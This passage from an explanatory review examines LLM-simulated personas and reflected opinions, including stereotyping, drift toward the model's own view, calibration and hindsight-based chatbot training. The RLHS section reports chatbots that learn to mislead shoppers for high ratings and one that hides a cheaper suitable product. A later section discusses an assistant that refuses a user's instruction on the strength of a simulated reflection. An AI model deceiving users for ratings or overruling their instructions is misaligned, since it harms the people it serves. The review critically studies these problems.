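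To test the idea, the researchers also asked people to imitate members of other groups, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members had said about themselves. For the question about what life is like in the group, they made 24 comparisons for each group, using six measures and four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The effect was weaker for some groups on political questions. It didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword one positively, because identity made little difference to those answers.

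Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the simulated answers closer to what Black participants had said, probably because people's names often appear alongside text they wrote. The change helped less with White personas, and it can't be used for traits that names don't indicate, such as impaired vision.

#### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed an early way to measure caricature in simulated answers. They call a persona's answer a caricature when it is easy to tell apart from the simulated answer of an unspecified person and dwells on the persona's identity instead of the topic.

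For the first feature, they trained a classifier to distinguish a persona's answers from those of "a person". For the second, they had GPT-4 write as the persona on a topic, as an unspecified person on the same topic, and as the persona with no topic. They found the words that best separated the last two sets of text and used them to build a scale running from topic to identity. If c is a text's position on that scale, then

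exaggeration = (c of persona on topic − c of person on topic) / (c of persona without topic − c of person on topic)

A score of 0 means that the persona sticks to the topic as closely as an unspecified person would, and 1 means that the persona writes as if there were no topic. For example, if the persona's text on the topic is at 0.1, the unspecified person's is at −0.2 and the persona's text without a topic is at 0.4, the score is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

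In simulated forum posts, the most exaggerated personas were non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so a developer might do better to ask whether the assistant should have mentioned the penalty than to ask what the woman thinks of banks.

Cheng and colleagues warn that text can pass their caricature test and still be stereotyped. When the prompt gave no topic, GPT-4 had a woman praise her new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona had low caricature scores.

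#### Swapping one label

When the answers are numbers, a developer can change only one label in a persona and measure how far the answers move. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, changing an employee's role moved the answers by 0.49 of a standard deviation, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and other staff. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among real people. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

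On average, then, these labels didn't have an exaggerated effect. The comparison is rough because real managers may also differ from their staff in age and education, while the swap changes only the job. Results may be worse on other subjects. Jang and colleagues compared simulated Koreans with national surveys and found that the simulations did not reliably reproduce demographic differences.

For simulated reflection, the developer should make the swap both before and after the persona receives the new information. If the penalty lowers a simulated nurse's rating by three points but an otherwise identical accountant's by one, the occupation label is affecting how the persona reacts. The developer needs follow-up answers from real nurses and accountants to tell whether the label should have that effect.

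#### Details that the model invents

A developer who knows only a few facts about each customer may ask a model to fill in the rest. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of doing this on about a million personas. The simplest contained only census facts, such as age, sex, race and state. For the others, models added objective details such as income, subjective ones such as political affiliation, or a free-form life story.

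The more of a persona a model had written, the further left the simulated answers shifted. In a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the census personas came closest to the real result, while the personas with the most invented detail voted Democratic in every state. The same shift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, although those results were presumably in the models' training data. Personas with more invented detail also preferred greener cars, the humanities to science and *La La Land* to *Transformers*, though Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare these with. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned right.

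The life stories were increasingly positive. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. A model filling out the nurse's persona might make her a proud volunteer and leave out her overdrawn account, which could be the main reason a withdrawal penalty would worry her.

DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project summary from Columbia University, attributes this "blue-shift" to richer personas. But the source of the extra detail matters. In Park and colleagues' study, adding people's real interviews and survey answers made twins more accurate and less stereotyped. The safest course is to add real facts and leave unknown ones blank. To check whether invented details affect the answers, the developer can remove them and ask the questions again.

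Developers can catch some faults before collecting any human answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, check whether simulated answers are logically consistent and whether they match stakeholders' expectations. None of the nine models they tested fully passed both checks. The second check needs care because stakeholders' expectations of a group may themselves be stereotypes.

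### The model's own opinion

Asking for a person's view "after careful thought" also risks producing what the model treats as the best-supported answer, in the woman's voice. This could happen because, in the text that models learn from, such phrases may often introduce the answer the writer thinks is right, and because developers train chatbots to give well-supported answers.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) looked for this in models that are now old. They generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposed views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A "default" agent, told only "You are an American", represented the model's own leaning. The agents took turns debating and rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10. They never saw one another's ratings or their own earlier ones.

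The partisans moved towards the default agent, whose opinions barely changed. The default agent leaned towards the Democrats on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republicans moved the most. The partisans drifted the same way when the default agent was absent, so its arguments can't have been the only cause. Even Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate. In an experiment in England that the paper cites, by contrast, discussion among like-minded partisans increased polarisation.

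The best evidence that the model's leaning was responsible came from changing it. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 answers written by a Republican persona. In the debates about racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training. The partisan agents' life stories hadn't changed, but their ratings also shifted in the new direction, which a general tendency to compromise wouldn't explain.

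#### Newer tests

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, show that simulated agents' opinions converge more with some models than with others. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and their answers to six fixed questions placed each of them between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of their positions started at 0.47 and fell to 0.12 with gpt-5.6-sol and 0.16 with claude-opus-5, but only to 0.34 with gpt-4.1.

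Even without discussion, claude-opus-5's agents converged to 0.14 just by answering the same questions repeatedly, while gpt-4.1's agents spread out to 0.60. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) makes the same point about measurement, that an answer can change merely because somebody asks the model again.

In another version, the prompts committed each agent firmly to one side. With all five models tested, every agent kept to its side when there was no discussion, but only 60 percent of claude-opus-5's agents did when there was one. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that interaction caused the drift. However, their control without discussion also removed each agent's own statements, and Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues suggest that writing statements can be enough to move an agent. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also had no human participants, so their study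 can't show which model behaves most like people.

A pull towards the model's own view can leave a trace that compromise can't. If agents only average one another's opinions, nobody can end up outside the range where the group began, so customers who start at four, four and five can't all arrive at two. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add a second force, which in simplified form gives

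new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

where the anchor is the model's internal belief, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. With an old opinion of 4, a neighbour at 5, an anchor at 1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the new opinion is 4 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 3.3, which is lower than either agent's starting point.

They fitted this equation to discussions in which three copies of the same model debated medical diagnoses. For Llama 3.1 70B, it explained 44 percent of the variation in opinion changes in discussions held back for testing, compared with about 5 percent without the anchor. For Qwen3-32B the anchor made little difference, and for gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions much worse. The agents had no personas and the questions had right answers, so the result may not apply to simulated customers. Real people can also move outside the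 starting range of opinions when somebody raises a new argument.

### A baseline that already knows too much

Information the model already has can also distort the simulated answer from before the reflection. If the model already associates deposits with penalties, it may give the woman's first answer as three instead of five, and the drop to two will understate the effect of the terms.

Let E be the change that the model would predict for somebody who truly didn't know the facts, and L the share of it that has already leaked into the simulated baseline. Then

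simulated change = (1 − L) × E

A simulated change of −1 could mean that E is −3 and the model estimates it correctly, but two-thirds of it has leaked because the model can't simulate ignorance of the penalty. It could also mean that the model simulates that ignorance with no leak but wrongly estimates that the terms are worth only one point. A developer can't tell which model she has from the difference between its "before" and "after" answers.

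Balanced briefings can make this worse. Suppose learning about the penalty lowers a customer's rating by three points and learning about the high interest rate raises it by one. A real customer who learns both facts lowers their rating by two points. If the simulated customer's first rating already reflects the penalty but not the interest rate, the same briefing raises it by one. The model could be right about the effect of each fact and still get the direction of the change wrong.

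The developer can detect leakage by quizzing the personas before the briefing and giving the same quiz to real customers. In the Twin-2K-500 data, nearly all the twins knew how many African countries there are, but only about a tenth of the people did. If 95 percent of personas but only 20 percent of customers know about early-withdrawal penalties, the simulated baseline isn't usable.

Fixing the problem is harder. The sentence "She doesn't know that there is a penalty" reveals the penalty to the model. Using an invented bank hides the exact terms, but the model can still draw on information about what deposits are usually like. Giving the model her real baseline answer fixes the starting point, but encourages the model to copy that answer. Ignorance may also be hard to maintain during a discussion. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which simulated people tended to converge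 on scientifically accurate information.

### Comparing opposed personas with no persona

A developer can test whether the model's own opinion affects the personas' answers by giving the same briefing to two personas with opposed views and to the model with no persona. The invented figures below are ratings from 0 to 10 of the statement "Banks should never charge for early withdrawal".

| | Before the briefing | After the briefing |
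|---|---|---|
| Persona who supports the statement | 9 | 7.5 |
| Persona who opposes it | 1 | 6 |
| Model with no persona | 7 | 7 |
| Real supporters | 9 | 8 |
| Real opponents | 1 | 3 |

The personas' final average is 6.75, close to the model's 7. It would be near 5 if they had simply moved toward each other. The gap between the personas shrinks from 8 points to 1.5, while the gap between the real groups shrinks only to 5.

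One question is weak evidence, so the developer should use many, run each several times and include a control that repeats the question without the briefing. The best questions are those on which the model's own answer is well away from the middle of the scale, because extreme answers often drift towards the middle anyway. It also helps to repeat the test on a second model with a different leaning, because if each model's personas move towards that model's own answer, the briefing can't be the whole explanation.

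Cheng and colleagues point out that an answer with no persona isn't neutral, because models tend to default to particular perspectives, such as Western, white and male ones. That doesn't matter much here, since the aim is to find out which views the model favours. A more serious difficulty is that the evidence may support the model's answer, in which case real people might move towards it too.

Real deliberation can also bring people's opinions closer together, so convergence alone doesn't prove that a simulation is wrong. Hewitt and colleagues report that the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls they used for comparison. In one set of Chuang and colleagues' human discussions, the spread of private opinions within groups fell by 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B's agents also converged, but their spread fell by 0.34, an excess that researchers could identify only by comparing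 the agents with the human groups.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be neutral, but this seems to do little. Li and colleagues tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality and saw no substantial difference. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap with human data.

A developer can instead ask the model for a distribution, such as the percentage of nurses in their forties who would give each rating. This avoids relying on many separate answers that all give the most likely rating. But the percentages may still reflect an outsider's picture of nurses or the model's own view of the advice. The developer also can't tell from them which rating this particular nurse would give.

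Repeated sampling, which means asking the same persona many times, shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. That variation is easy to mistake for diversity. With equal numbers of answers from each persona,

total variance = variance of the personas' average answers + average variance of each persona's repeated answers

If every persona answers 3 half the time and 5 the other half, the answers have a standard deviation of 1, which might match that of the real customers' answers. But every persona has the same average answer, so the simulation shows no differences between customers.

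Base models are language models that haven't had the training that turns them into assistants. They may keep more of the variety in their training text and show less of a developer's preferred tone. But that text still includes outsiders' accounts of other groups, and the people who write most online aren't a random sample of the people a study might simulate, such as bank customers. *Before You Poll with LLMs* cites recent work suggesting that base models fail in similar ways.

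Fine-tuning on real people can correct excessive agreement. With Llama trained on human conversations, Chuang and colleagues found that the spread of private opinions fell by 0.06, slightly less than it did among people. But in the digital-twin studies, fine-tuning widened the spread of answers without making the differences between twins more accurate. Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment shows that fine-tuning can also replace one leaning with another. A model trained on last year's customers may pull everyone's simulated answers towards those customers' average view.

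Calibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its answers afterwards. The developer collects real follow-up answers from some customers, fits

calibrated answer = a + b × simulated answer

and applies the result to the others. This can correct an average that is too high or too low. It can't improve the correlation with real answers, because stretching or shifting the answers leaves the customers in the same order, or exactly reverses it if b is negative. In the earlier example from *Plausible but Not Valid*, the real spread was about twelve times the simulated one. Multiplying the differences between simulated people by twelve would match the spread, but many of those differences may be chance. A correction that works for one briefing may also fail for another if the model overshoots on the first and moves the wrong way on the second.

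If a developer has real answers to calibrate a language model with, a simpler method may do as well. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the spread of answers to each question and the correlations between questions. Fitted to other employees' answers, the copula scored 0.82 on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, about the same as the best language model's 0.81. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. Unlike a language model, the copula can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet, but for such a question there are also no real answers to calibrate the language model with.

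## When to use a simulated answer and when to ask the person

A simulation that needs correcting with real answers can still save work, depending on how people use its output. If a simulated nurse objects to the withdrawal penalty, the developer can pass the objection on to a real nurse, who can ignore it if it doesn't apply to her. But if the developer uses the simulated rating to decide where the real nurse's savings go, she may not discover a mistake until she needs the money.

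The table ranks five uses from least to most demanding, mainly by how easily somebody would notice an error.

| Use | Who would notice a mistake | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments a person hasn't met | The person, on reading them | Whether the arguments are true and include the ones real people raise |
| Piloting a study | The researchers, when they run the real study | Whether the simulation reveals faults planted on purpose |
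| Estimating a group's average change | Nobody, unless some of the group answer again | Whether it predicted earlier changes better than a no-change baseline |
| Supplying a training signal | Users, after they have acted on the advice | Whether it ranks replies as people do once they know the outcome |
| Deciding on one person's behalf | The person, perhaps too late | Whether it predicts individual changes of mind, and whether she agreed to its use |

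### Finding arguments and piloting studies

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to raise arguments rather than to predict public opinion, and they treat these as separate uses that each need their own validation. Their Korean personas, simulated with GPT-6-sol, predicted opinion poorly. On eight policy questions, they differed from national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. But during the debates the personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides.

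A developer who only wants arguments may not need a debate. Sealed monologues scored at least as high as the debates on how well agents justified their views, how much they considered the common good and how respectful they were. Language models gave these scores, which don't measure whether an argument is true or new to anyone.

The developer should have somebody check the facts in the simulation's list of considerations, then compare the list with what real customers raise. Suppose interviews with 30 customers produce 20 different considerations about fixed deposits, and the simulation produces 14 of them. That is 70 percent, but the missing six could all come from customers who live from one payday to the next. The developer also shouldn't treat the number of personas who make an argument as evidence of how many people would find it convincing.

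A pilot with simulated customers might reveal that a question is ambiguous before anybody pays real customers to answer it. It can also raise false alarms. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, the phrase "those people" seems to have confused Gemini, although the human participants understood it from the rest of the survey. A simulated pilot will also miss that a leaflet is too long for people to finish if the model processes every clause. Researchers can test the pilot by planting faults, such as a reversed scale or a missing page, and checking whether the simulated answers expose them.

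Researchers shouldn't use a simulated effect to decide how many people to recruit. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a study that relied on a simulated effect this inflated would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people it needed.

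### Correcting an average with real follow-ups

Suppose a pollster simulates how 1,000 people's support for a housing bill would change after they read a briefing. On a 0-to-10 scale, the average simulated change is +1.4. The pollster then picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, gives them the briefing and asks them again. The average simulated change for those 100 is also +1.4, but their real change is +0.2. The pollster can correct the estimate by adding the average gap between the real and simulated changes:

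corrected estimate = simulated average for everyone + average of (real − simulated) in the sample

This gives 1.4 + (0.2 − 1.4) = +0.2. The simulation has added nothing, since the 100 real answers already gave +0.2 by themselves.

It can help when the sample is unusual by chance. If the simulated change had been +1.6 for the 100 but still +1.4 for everyone, the sample might contain slightly too many people who are easily moved. The corrected estimate would then be 1.4 + (0.2 − 1.6) = 0. But this adjustment is an improvement only if the simulation can tell who is easily moved. A better formula therefore includes a weight, λ, for how far to trust it:

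corrected estimate = real average in the sample + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average in the sample)

The simple correction sets λ to 1, while setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The best value is

λ = r × (standard deviation of real changes / standard deviation of simulated changes)

where r is the correlation between real and simulated change scores. With this weight and a very large number of simulated people, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − r²) times what the real answers alone would give. So n follow-ups are worth

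effective sample = n / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.2, 100 follow-ups are worth about 104, so the simulations save the pollster about four interviews. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 133, and if r is 0.8, about 278. Noise in people's answers makes high correlations hard to reach. In the earlier example, where answers were as unreliable as those in Twin-2K-500, even a perfect forecast of true change correlated at only 0.47 with measured change. At that correlation, 100 follow-ups would be worth about 128.

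The simple correction, which sets λ to 1, can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the simulation. If the real and simulated changes have the same spread and their correlation r is 0.2, this correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. The 100 follow-ups then give only as much precision as about 63 would without the simulation.

This works only if the people who answer again are a random sample. If those who disliked the briefing don't return, the correction will bias the estimate for all 1,000 people. To skip the follow-ups altogether, a pollster needs evidence that the simulation correctly predicted both the direction and the size of the change after several earlier briefings on similar subjects. The simulations of the Korean nuclear poll would not have met that standard.

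#### Which questions need the most people

A survey usually has many questions, and a simulation may be useful for some and useless for others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, work out how to divide a fixed number of human answers among them. They define a question's "rectification difficulty", A, as the variance that remains after making the best use of the simulated answers. The number of people to ask is then proportional to

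√(importance × A / cost per answer)

Suppose two equally important questions cost the same to ask, but A is 1 for the easier one and 4 for the harder one. With 300 answers to collect, the rule assigns 100 to the easier question and 200 to the harder one. The variances of the two estimates then add up to 1/100 + 4/200 = 0.030, compared with 0.033 if each question gets 150.

Nobody knows A before people have answered, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan train a model on past questions that have both human and simulated answers, and use it to predict A from the wording of a new question. A bad prediction wastes some interviews but doesn't bias the final estimate, because real answers still correct the simulated ones.

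The method reduced mean squared error by 11.4 percent on Twin-2K-500 and 10.5 percent on a large American election survey from 2024, compared with dividing the interviews equally and using only human answers. That is roughly like saving one interview in ten. Most of the gain came from asking more people the harder questions. Combining human and simulated answers without changing the allocation reduced the error by only 3.6 and 1.5 percent. The best weight for the simulated answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in Twin-2K-500 and 40 of the 133 in the election survey.

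These were ordinary survey answers, not records of people changing their minds. To use the method to predict how people's answers change after reflection, a pollster would need an archive of past briefings with real answers from before and after each one, which few organisations have.

### Training a chatbot on hindsight

Simulated answers have to meet a higher standard when they are used to train a model than when they are used to make an estimate, because training reinforces whatever replies score well. If a simulated customer is too easily impressed by confident claims, a pollster gets a slightly inflated average, but a chatbot trained on that customer's ratings can learn to make confident claims.

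*RLHS* addresses one source of this problem. In its main test, a simulated customer wants to buy a product that meets a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A shop has three models, each with a price and eight features. The shop's chatbot can see all the details, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three or nothing. The customer then compares the service with that of another shop's chatbot, either right away (immediate feedback) or after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement (hindsight).

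The paper's argument turns on where the customer's expectations come from:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given outcomes drawn from a separate model of the world

A false claim about 8K resolution raises the immediate rating but doesn't change the simulated outcome, as long as the world model that generates the outcome never sees the conversation. The chatbot therefore doesn't benefit from misleading the customer about that outcome, even if the world model is somewhat inaccurate. But if the world model rarely simulates people needing their savings early, the chatbot will still learn to recommend fixed deposits too often.

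The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to play the customer and simulate the outcomes, and trained two smaller models as chatbots. They scored each purchase for "true utility", which was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When trained with immediate feedback, one version of Llama 2 7B ended with an average simulated rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. When trained with hindsight, it had a lower rating of 0.41 but a higher true utility of +0.18.

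#### The test on people

The researchers then had 200 people try chatbots based on Llama 3 8B in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

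| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Real people's second ratings are strong evidence that simulated hindsight can train a better adviser, at least for simple purchases.

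*RLHS* is much weaker evidence that a model can predict an individual's second thoughts. The researchers told participants what they needed, so the outcome almost entirely determined how they would react. Anyone who needs 8K resolution and receives a television without it has the same reason to be annoyed. Real customers have their own priorities. Two women might both pay the penalty for closing a fixed deposit early, and one might be furious while the other is glad that the penalty kept her from spending the money for three years. To predict their reactions, a simulation would need information about what the penalty means to each of them. *RLHS* leaves such personal differences to future work.

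The researchers also checked the simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each dealt with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop they preferred. The model agreed with the majority all ten times, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95 percent of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority three times in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of a perfect score. And if participants split 16 to 14, a model that agreed with the majority would be wrong about 14 people. The paper doesn't mention telling participants how their purchases turned out, so the check seems to cover immediate preferences, not hindsight.

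In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, calling it the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The customer had no cause for complaint, because the dishwasher did have adjustable racks. Hindsight about the chosen product alone can therefore reward a chatbot for hiding a better one. The paper also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the outcome information. The woman with the deposit would need something similar to learn that another bank offered the same rate without a penalty.

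#### Later work

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, makes much the same criticism of ratings collected in a single session. It adds that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into the frequent signals that training needs.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward directly from a simulated user instead of using a separate model to judge the conversation. A small assistant trained this way met more of the requirements on a benchmark checklist, and training took much less computation. The checklist measures the quality of replies, so a higher score doesn't show that users would be happier with the advice a month later.

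*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) comes closer to covering what *RLHS* leaves out. It starts with a written description of a user and a real conversation the user had. Several models simulate the conversation from the description, and judges compare the simulated user's behaviour with the real user's. Another model then rewrites the description to correct the differences, and the process repeats. The paper also calls this "hindsight feedback", but the feedback is about the simulation's mistakes rather than the consequences of advice. A developer could combine the corrected description with simulated outcomes, then test whether the combination ranks two replies as the real user does after living with the advice.

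### Letting the system ask when it is unsure

A simulation could answer the easy questions for a person and leave her the rest. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built such a system for people who answer paid online surveys. Each of 88 workers answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys. GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The system filled in a prediction if the model gave it a probability above 75 percent, and otherwise left the question to the worker.

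The twins answered 51.1 percent of the questions and deferred the rest. To measure accuracy, the researchers had the workers answer all the questions themselves before seeing any prediction. The twins' average error was 1.22 points overall and 0.97 on the questions they answered, which implies about 1.5 on the ones they deferred. So the model's confidence helped separate easier questions from harder ones. But some of the easier questions may have been easy because nearly everyone gives the same answer, and the study doesn't compare the twins with the item mean.

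The 75 percent figure is also misleading if read as the chance of being right. If at least three quarters of the automatic answers had been exact, the rest would have had to miss by nearly four points on average to produce an average error of 0.97. It is much more likely that the model was overconfident. Developers should compare the model's stated confidence with how often its answers match real ones. For answers given after reflection, this requires real follow-ups with people. Simulated agents often settle firmly on the view the model favours, so the model's confidence about what someone would say after reflection may be especially unreliable.

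The right threshold depends on what is at stake. If p is the true probability that the simulated answer is correct, the system should ask the person whenever

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

A threshold of 75 percent makes sense if a mistake is four times as bad as asking. That may be about right for a survey question. But if asking takes a dollar's worth of the woman's time and putting her savings in the wrong account costs her $200, the system should ask unless it is more than 99.5 percent sure.

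Asking is also more complicated when the system needs her considered answer. If it only asks her to rate the advice, she will give it a five again. It first has to show her the terms and give her time to read them.

In the survey at the end, 70.5 percent of the workers named automating tasks as a key benefit, but only 5.7 percent fully trusted the twin, and 42 percent wanted to monitor its decisions.

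### Overruling someone in her own name

Better accuracy would not remove every objection to deciding for someone. Suppose the woman tells her bank's assistant to close the deposit, and it refuses because its simulation predicts that she would want to keep it after thinking for an hour. The assistant would be overruling her instruction because of something she hasn't said, while claiming to respect her wishes. An openly paternalistic bank would at least have to admit to overruling her.

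The objection holds even if the prediction is correct. People are entitled to make many decisions without studying them for an hour first, and the fact that someone would agree after an hour doesn't mean they have agreed. Whoever runs the simulation also chooses the kind of reflection. Ten minutes with the terms led the woman to a two, and an hour with other savers led her to a four, so a bank that preferred the four could choose to simulate the hour. According to the philosophical objections to ideal advisers, she also might not accept that her reflected self has any authority over her.

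The danger is greater when the model estimates her interests directly. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) includes prompts that ask a model to score, from 0 to 100, how much a person would benefit in the short and long term if a policy passed or failed. One version asks for the person's well-being in five-year steps. In political theory, a delegate votes as the people they represent wish, while a trustee votes for what they judge to be good for those people. A person has the final say on whether a delegate has reported her wishes correctly, but she can't check a trustee's score in the same way, because she will only experience what happens if the policy passes or what happens if it fails, not both.

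#### Showing her the simulated answer

The most direct reply is to show the woman the simulated answer and let her accept or reject it. The assistant could say that she may want to lower her rating because closing the deposit early would cost six months' interest. If she reads this and still gives the advice a five, her rating overrides the simulated answer.

This works only if she feels free to disagree. A message that begins "Your considered view is two" may influence her more than the penalty does, particularly if she assumes the computer has found something she missed. It is better to show her the reason without the number. The developer then moves from the most demanding use of simulation, predicting her rating accurately, to the least demanding, finding a true and relevant argument.

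Developers can also test whether a person's acceptance of a simulated answer is evidence that it is accurate. They could show some volunteers their own simulated answer and others an answer simulated for a stranger, and explain the experiment afterwards. If 70 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second accept the answer, people are mostly agreeing with whatever answer they are shown.

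When a chatbot's training uses millions of simulated ratings, showing people every one isn't practical. But the developer can show a random sample to the people being simulated, and stop using the ratings if those people often reject them. For decisions that can't wait, the person could say in advance which kinds the system may make, and keep the right to reverse them.

### Helping real people reflect

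A language model can help a person reflect instead of simulating her reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that does this. The user starts with a value, such as respect, and criticises several examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider. She explains why each does or doesn't matter, and can revise her view.

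The system then looks for an example it finds hard to judge. If p is the probability it gives to "respectful", its uncertainty is

uncertainty = 1 − |p − (1 − p)|

The uncertainty score is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the system is certain. The system asks the person about the most uncertain example and adds their explanation to the record.

In one study, 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. In another, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Participants each labelled 50 scenarios after the reflective dialogue. The 9 to 12 percent gain in accuracy mentioned earlier is for predicting these labels, compared with a version that used the participants' explanations without the dialogue.

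The participants didn't label the scenarios before the conversation, so the study can't show how much the conversation changed their views. The improvement may come partly from the model having more of their reasoning as input. The participants also all came from one university.

Hewitt and colleagues tested a more casual kind of help on a far larger scale in their experiment comparing chatbot conversations to deliberative polls. After discussing policy with a chatbot, 44 percent of participants said it had changed their views on at least one proposal. On a 0-to-10 scale, their answers moved an average of 0.94 points in either direction on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave. Some of that movement would have happened without the conversation.

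Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, and this association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, so the match seems to come from discussing the proposals, not just from chatting with a model or answering twice.

Hewitt and colleagues don't propose the comparison as a training target, and they note that a chatbot might produce the same shifts in quite different ways. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for matching the polls could end up with one that pushes people towards the published results without giving them good reasons.

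The six chatbots in the experiment also influenced people in very similar ways. If millions of people use such systems to think through their decisions, a shared slant could move them all in the same direction, and comparing one chatbot with another wouldn't reveal it. To detect it, developers would need to compare users with people who received the same information without a chatbot.
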